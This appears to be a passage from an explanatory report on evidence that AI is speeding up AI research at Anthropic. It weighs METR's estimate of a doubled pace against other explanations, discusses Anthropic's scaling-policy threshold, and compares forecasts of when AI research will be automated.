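The public case for a speedup rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread that replots METR's graph, puts the recent rise at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year in the earlier period.

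The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysing the scores. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower than the main estimate of 1.9 because the main analysis understates Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make 1.4 too low. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

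Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that adding unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Individual scores are also imprecise. In the public index, Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3, with a range from 129.9 to 138.7. That range spans 8.8 points, more than half the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A trend through many models is more reliable than any one score, but METR had only about a year of models to estimate the new trend from.

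METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) summarised it more broadly, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is uncertain how far the result extends to messier work and warns that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was. METR's reasons for the guess are redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

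The 80% refers to the situation now, but METR thinks other causes probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It confidently rules out only faster growth in training compute, so several other explanations could each account for part of the change.

#### A single jump in model size

Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's Opus series. Its scores were so high that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether they were a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Moving to a larger model raises scores once, but a straight line drawn through that jump looks like a faster trend.

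In the replotted data, the jump seems to be only part of the explanation. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, whereas a jump with no later change in pace fits badly. If the new slope begins ten weeks after Mythos first appears in the data, it is 1.69 times the earlier one. Without the Mythos models, the recent Opus models rise even faster, by about 35 points a year. dprkay suspects that they are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the outputs of Mythos. These are one person's fits to a few points, but they show that a reader who believes in the jump can still accept a large acceleration.

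METR's finding about training compute makes the jump harder to explain, since a bigger model normally needs more compute. Mythos could have been on the old compute trend if Anthropic trained the next Opus models with less compute than the trend predicts. The published data aren't enough to confirm this.

#### More reinforcement learning

Anthropic may have come late to a change that other companies had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that the best public scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that this change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's own scores did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not good enough then. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause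 as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Epoch AI's findings support the first half of this argument. On three of the four measures it examined, progress had sped up since 2023, and two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models brought a single jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. A new training method can therefore keep progress at a higher pace for a long time without help from AI systems that do research, so Anthropic's sustained high pace is weak evidence for METR's 80%.

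We can tell the two explanations apart by watching whether Anthropic's progress slows. Rapid growth in reinforcement learning can't last, and dprkay thinks its share of training compute may already be too high to double again. If reinforcement learning is the main cause, progress should slow as that growth ends, unless some new method replaces it. METR had access to Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning, so it may already have good reasons to prefer its own explanation.

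#### More staff and more experiments

Two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if staff numbers grew faster than they had in the years used for comparison. Even then, if labour and experiment compute matter equally, an extra doubling of staff makes software progress only about 40% faster, and overall progress about 20% faster if software accounts for half of it.

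Experiment compute is a stronger candidate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45.

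Suppose AI triples the effective amount of labour. That alone speeds up software progress by a factor of 3^0.55, or about 1.8. Tripling research compute as well multiplies the speed by another 3^0.45, or about 1.6, making progress three times as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of this gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its true share is below half.

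An incentive to buy more compute is weaker evidence than a record of purchases, but Anthropic could probably afford to buy more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year in early 2026. If Anthropic bought chips because AI was useful, a history of its progress could fairly credit AI with the resulting gains, but a software singularity has to happen without the extra chips.

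#### Tuning to benchmarks

Anthropic could also have become better at preparing models for the kinds of tests in AECI. Benchmark makers respond to new models, and model developers respond to new benchmarks, so dprkay wonders whether such an index tends to produce straight lines regardless of how the underlying abilities change. A constant amount of tuning would raise early and late scores alike, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if it increased after October 2025.

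One small experiment suggests that newer models are also more useful to people doing research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight working hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This task is much closer to real AI research than a benchmark question is. But a script's running time is easy to measure, so the pilot can't show whether the speed-up extends to parts of research where progress is harder to measure.

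### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Her answer is about tenfold, far above most estimates in the previous section.

Cotra begins with overall capability, which she treats as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole speedup. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. At twice the pace, Anthropic makes four units a year. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms have to contribute three, or three times their earlier amount. If algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens her range to between two and three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

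Next, she assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, rising with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the required uplift is between 4 and 9.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and new chips used to grow just fast enough to offset this. When algorithms improve faster, the easy ideas run out faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months of rapid progress is about 10, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 with the company's internal models, but people have misjudged their own speed before.

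The second step makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the first two steps to different figures, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half of all progress.

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

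If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI caused only 80% of the increase, the required uplift is about 6. With METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, the required uplift is close to what Anthropic's staff were already reporting in the spring.

The square root is a strong assumption too. If experiment compute had tripled relative to its old path, as in Tadepalli's argument, a threefold uplift would be enough to triple algorithmic progress. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute than Cotra assumes, the uplift has to be larger. With ρ at −0.4, as in the earlier table on compute bottlenecks, tripling algorithmic progress would take 22 times the labour.

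More direct evidence points to a lower figure. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6. Anthropic's staff reported a twofold gain with Opus 4.6. As a rough check, multiplying that by the 1.8 from METR's pilot gives 3.6 for Fable 5. This is only an illustration, because the pilot used one task and Anthropic's staff have since had access to better models.

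An uplift of 10 in October is possible, but it would mean that AI's help had grown severalfold in about half a year. Otherwise, either the pace has increased by less than METR thinks, or something other than AI labour caused much of the increase. Cotra's calculation is most useful for showing that a doubled pace and a small uplift are hard to reconcile.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the pace has doubled also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

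The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates Anthropic's risk report to August 14. The report covered the period up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

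Calling 1.97 "not yet" 2 was accurate but told the public very little, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic also kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best tests of research tasks had saturated.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, not the harm a model could do. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

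In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. The policy's wording allows both views. METR compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The condition about AI's role is easier to meet because that role only has to be plausible. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and nothing about the feedback loop changes at exactly 2.

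### Evidence from outside Anthropic

If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, other companies that rely heavily on coding agents should be speeding up too, but the public evidence that they are is weak. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, at different times, and that the best public scores are not rising four times as fast as they did before 2024. METR's time horizons don't show a recent speedup either, since the latest doubling time is slightly longer than the one for models since 2024.

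This comparison is imperfect because the newest tasks have only estimated lengths and the results leave out unreleased models, which can change the estimate, as METR's data from Anthropic showed. OpenAI's figures on its own work don't suggest a sudden acceleration either. Naam reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. But impossible or vague requests can hold that measure down even when the models are improving quickly.

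Researchers can also look for an effect in the rate of discoveries, which does not depend on anyone's benchmark. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three because the feedback loop has to produce better ones. But discoveries in any of these fields can also increase because more people are searching or because they are spending more on computing. In cybersecurity, a company that starts looking harder for flaws will also find more of them, even with the same tools.

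A record that stops in August also omits much of the recent wave of results in mathematics. Those results make it very hard to deny that AI has sped up discovery in at least one field, but they are weaker evidence of a speedup in AI research, where ideas are harder to check.

### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

METR's findings are good evidence that AI's help to researchers is now improving the models they build. They make it less likely that researchers lose nearly all the time they save on coding to unnecessary code, meetings and waiting for experiments. But an acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with staff and computing power held constant, and Anthropic was adding both. The rapid growth in OpenAI researchers' spending on agents shows that using more AI labour also takes more computing power.

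A self-sustaining acceleration would make the curve keep getting steeper, but METR's main estimate describes a single change, from one steady rate before October 2025 to a higher steady rate afterwards. dprkay suspects that continued steepening has begun, with progress at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and about twice the old pace more recently. The data are too noisy to distinguish this pattern from a single change, and faster growth in experiment compute could also cause continued steepening.

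Cotra's third step shows how hard it is just to sustain a faster pace. Suppose staff and experiment compute each used to double every year, and this was just enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. Sustaining twice that pace without faster growth in compute would require total research labour to double three times a year. Hiring provides one of those doublings, so AI uplift would have to provide the other two by doubling every six months. To sustain three times the old pace, the uplift would have to double every three months.

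The gains reported by Anthropic's staff have risen from 1.5 in August 2025 to about 12 now, doubling roughly every five months. If the reports are accurate, that growth is enough to sustain a doubled pace of algorithmic progress but not a tripled one. The reports are too unreliable for a firm conclusion, and the calculation relies on Cotra's assumptions. But the calculation shows that AI can improve very rapidly while the pace of progress stays level.

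We also can't tell from a doubled pace how much each further improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9% per point, less than the 15% the loop needed. METR reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

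Anthropic could make this question easier to answer by publishing its research headcount and experiment compute with each AECI score. If scores kept rising faster while headcount and compute grew no faster than before, the main explanations left besides AI speeding up research would be reinforcement learning and benchmark tuning. A stricter test would be to give some research teams newer models, keep their staff and chips fixed, and measure how much faster they improved their algorithms.

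## How do forecasters arrive at dates and probabilities?

Forecasters date the automation of AI research in three main ways. Some use a model to extend a measured trend until it reaches a chosen threshold. Others weigh the evidence themselves and state a probability. Research groups also collect answers from panels. Recent forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they refer to very different events.

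### Extending the time horizon

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which a leading company has superhuman AI coders in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of its probability on later years.

The dates came from a separate calculation in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder". By the paper's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 such agents for every human research engineer, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition leaves out choosing experiments, so the estimate concerns the coding claim.

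Their simpler method extends METR's time horizon from these starting values:

- In March 2025, the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.
- The horizon doubles every 4.5 months.
- A superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years in Eli Lifland's median estimate, and 1.5 months in Nikola Jurkovic's. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but that METR's tidier tasks would require far more.
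- Making the AI fast and cheap enough takes another four months, and unreleased models are about 1.2 months ahead of public ones.

Lifland's requirement, going from 15 minutes to ten working years, takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months, which gives spring 2031. Jurkovic's takes ten doublings, which gives the end of 2028. The method's median was still 2027 for both forecasters because they also allowed growth to speed up. They assumed AI would help with research along the way, and they gave a 40–45% chance that, even without this help, each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case, Lifland's 16 doublings would take about 37 months.

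Published criticism concentrated on the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The AI's time horizon then passes every possible requirement, whether a week or a thousand years, before the end of 2028. The starting point hardly matters, since a model with a 15-second horizon in March 2025 would reach every horizon by the same date. The choice of curve therefore influences the result much more than the measured data do.

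Lifland and Jurkovic gave two reasons for the curve. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, and METR's doubling time had fallen from seven months to 3.5. Critics replied that the second reason counted the same evidence twice, because the model already assumed that AI was speeding up research, and that speedup alone could explain the shorter doubling time.

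After this kind of feedback, Lifland moved the method's median from 2027 to 2029 in May 2025. The forecasters also found a mistake in their code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress toward a superhuman coder. For example, halfway between a 1.1-fold and an 8.5-fold speed-up, the program used 3.06 when it should have used 1.87. The mistake shifted the model's median by about nine months.

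### Adding up what a benchmark leaves out

Their other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had also tested people for up to eight hours. A curve fitted to the best AI scores reaches the level of the best people in 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what such an AI would still lack, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

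| Missing ability | Lifland, months | FutureSearch, months |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The simulation adds the full ranges, not just the medians, then shortens the total to account for AI's help. The resulting median dates were 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch.

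This method is less elegant than a single curve, but it makes the disagreement easier to see. FutureSearch expected AI to master longer tasks sooner than Lifland did, but expected learning to work without ready-made tests to take three times as long as he estimated. Later evidence that agents do best where their work is easy to check suggests that gap is important. Most of the estimates are guesses, though, and the forecasters say they had good data only for task length and for cost and speed.

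Each forecaster finally adjusted for whatever the models left out, such as politics, the wider economy and mistakes in the models. The overall medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

### The model that replaced it

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model*. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

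The model takes in forecasts of a company's staff and computing power, along with estimates of current AI ability, how fast that ability is growing and how much of it an automated coder needs. It then repeats a cycle:

1. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which stands for the AI's overall ability.
2. Ability determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research judgement is.
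3. Human and automated coders, together with experiment compute, determine how many experiments the company can run. Better judgement makes each experiment more valuable.
4. The experiments improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute for the next cycle.

Running the model many times with different inputs gives a range of dates for each milestone. The milestone after the automated coder is the superhuman AI researcher, when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The last milestones are AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and superintelligence.

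In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objected that the new model had the same weakness as the old one. The new model had 33 inputs, and changing the one that controls whether time horizons accelerate could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasters' dates also changed with their reading of time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of METR's newer data, and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The second change, which rests on his impression of one model, removes about 1.6 doublings and so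 brings the date forward by roughly six months.

By August 2026, the team preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI had doubled coding speed, that the speed multiplier minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the right threshold is 40-fold, the date moves by only about five months. By contrast, Lifland's original range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, a span of nearly 14 doublings, or about five years of progress.

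Uplift is therefore a better quantity to extrapolate if anyone can measure it. METR can measure time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough. Kinniment and colleagues also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, which reduces the advantage of using time horizons.

### The revision of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had about doubled did not fit the model well. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

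Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their dates sharply forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

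| Basis of the forecast | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research AI does at each level of supervision | Late 2027 |
| Rising gain in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of a software singularity by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
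| The full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The six methods share much of their evidence, so their similar dates confirm each other less than they appear to. Several depend on figures from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of those figures, and an error in either would shift several dates together. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software singularity happens, so it isn't evidence that one will.

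The earliest date, February 2027, needs the most caution. To get it, the forecasters kept the model's equations and discarded every run that didn't match METR's estimate. Fewer than one run in 25 survived. Those runs may have the right inputs, but the equations or METR's estimate could also be wrong. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times what it was, which would put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.24. Adding the condition that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May also made the dates later, because runs that meet this condition accelerate more gradually than the typical run that reaches 1.7 by November.

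Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had been so far off. The revision is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but its precise dates deserve less confidence than its direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thinks the direction is right, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A model with eight inputs

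Kwa built his alternative in about 15 hours in February 2026. It avoids time horizons entirely and rests on two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

- S is algorithmic efficiency, C is computing power and L is human labour.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ are how strongly labour and compute speed up research.
- β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.
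- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v is how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows.

The first equation is the earlier growth equation with compute added. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f), the limit set by Amdahl's law.

The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. This date depends most on β and v, and there is little evidence for either. Under Kwa's range for v, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take AI from 50% of the tasks to 73%, and between about 1,000-fold and 240-million-fold to take it from 50% to 99%. At the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, going from 50% to 99% would take between under three years and about seven and a half years.

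Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions: AI never quite automates 100% of the tasks, easy tasks can't substitute for hard ones, and ability doesn't accelerate unless the inputs do. The last two rule out much of the feedback in the AI Futures model. Together with the absence of a separate term for research judgement, they make a software singularity impossible in Kwa's model. Most runs still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, but growth in computing power contributes more to that than growth in labour. The 2032 date is therefore a forecast of automation without a software singularity.

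Some of the model's inputs may already be out of date. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of research tasks in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.3 to 2. Cotra infers a tenfold uplift for Anthropic, which would put the share at 90% by October, but even the model's most favourable inputs would raise it to only about 80% by then. If Cotra is right, the model's forecast of 2032 is too late, though it may still be right if the true uplift is nearer 3.

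Kwa gives little weight to the exact year. His stronger claim is that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it down. A reader of his post found that much confidence implausible. The objection has some force, because forecasters have to weigh the possibility of a stall, which is hard to build into a model of smooth curves.

### From 15% to just under 30%

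Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lists surprises and asks how much each should change his forecast. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of full automation of AI research within about four years at around 25%. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that very short timelines looked about half as likely as before. His probability of full automation by the end of 2028 fell to about 15%, then rose to just under 30% in early 2026.

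The rise came partly because two rounds of new models in a row had beaten his expectations, and agents were completing software projects that would take people months or years. He also expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, and thought that better tools around the models would get more out of them. He believed time horizons had begun to grow faster than exponentially on software tasks that are easy to check. However, he thought the models still had poor judgement, and that it was improving much more slowly than their other skills.

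Greenblatt gives two figures because he distinguishes two events. He puts the chance of "parity" by the end of 2028 at 30%. At parity, a company would lose less by firing everyone in AI research than by going back to the AI of 2020, though people could still be very useful to it. He puts the chance of full automation, where firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%, at perhaps 26%.

He calls these numbers unstable and says he changed them noticeably within a single week. They also predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found far more acceleration than the factor of 1.15 to 1.3 he had expected for 2026. If he reasons as he did in his earlier revisions, this result should raise his probability, but he might doubt how much of the acceleration came from AI.

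Greenblatt's forecast shows that the gap between two median dates can overstate the typical delay between the events. His median for parity is early 2031, and his median for AI that beats top experts at everything is about 3.5 years later. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the second step to take only about 1.75 years. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and together those chances push the median for the later event further back than a typical delay would. Reaching parity early also suggests that the second step will be quick.

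### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra goes furthest, in the subtitle of her November post: "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The extrapolation starts from her estimate that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Better AI should speed them up further, which should bring better AI sooner. Earlier in 2026, her median forecast for parity in AI research had been early 2030.

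Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes the word "naively" in Cotra's post as her acknowledgment of how much the extrapolation simplifies. The extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding, a condition stated in the subtitle. Cotra's own calculation also accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which counteracts the acceleration.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, about 12, keeps doubling every five months. In a year it would be about 63. If we apply Cotra's square-root rule, assume half of progress comes from algorithms, and ignore ideas getting harder to find, overall progress would then be about 4.5 times its old pace. The year as a whole would bring about three years of progress at the old pace. That would be extraordinary, but it would produce superintelligence within the year only if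 superintelligence were about three years away at that pace. If it were further away, the uplift would have to double faster and faster to get there in time.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reaches a less extreme view from similar evidence. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Earlier in the year, he would probably have said this was most of a decade away.

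### Asking panels

Panels make a forecast less dependent on one person's impressions. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grew by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

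When the panel was asked to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. AI beating people at day-long tasks would change little, because many of the forecasters already expected it.

The groups remained far apart on how acceleration would affect the world. They considered four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling within a year, or a greater risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. For every outcome, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability. Superforecasters were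 split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. With 18 participants, the figures are only suggestive, but the explanations help show why people who agree about AI research can disagree about its consequences.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047, assuming the milestone is reached this century. The panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's mathematical results and METR's assessment, but even a large revision would probably leave its dates far from the AI Futures Project's. Part of the gap exists because the panel's milestone requires AI to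 outperform professionals in every such occupation.

Narrower questions are easier to settle. FutureSearch (2026) estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own warning thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027. In October, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon still listed the thresholds as not reached. The forecast depends on what the company discloses and how strictly it interprets its definitions, as well as on what its AI can do.

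### Why the answers differ

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could mean a 5% chance or a 65% one. Even exact figures are hard to compare unless forecasters clearly define the event they are predicting.

| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | Medians of 2030 and 2028 |
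| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Parity in AI research | Greenblatt, early 2026 | 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Full automation of AI research | Greenblatt, early 2026 | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Kwa, February 2026 | Median of 2032 |
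| Company reports crossing its threshold | FutureSearch, October 2026 | 31% by the end of 2027, for Google DeepMind |
| Threefold acceleration for two years | METR's pilot panel, August 2025 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 |
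| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | Medians of 2050 and 2047, if this century |
| Superintelligence | Cotra, November 2026 | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |

None of these is a forecast of a software singularity. The first two rows are about coding and the next six about research. The pilot panel's threefold acceleration could come from more chips as well as better software, and the remaining rows describe how capable AI becomes, whatever the cause. To estimate the chance of a software singularity, a reader also has to judge whether progress would keep accelerating with computing power held fixed.

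Forecasters also reach different dates because they extend different trends. Extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, while extending Anthropic's records of how much work AI does gives late 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the same records and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such records may overstate real automation if people hand over the easiest work first.

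Forecasters disagree most about what happens after AI research is automated. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence only about the automation of AI research. In the AI Futures model, AI that beats experts at everything is a later milestone on the same path, so faster automation brings it closer. People with long timelines often reject that link because they expect that milestone to require data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR's measurements at Anthropic don't address that objection.

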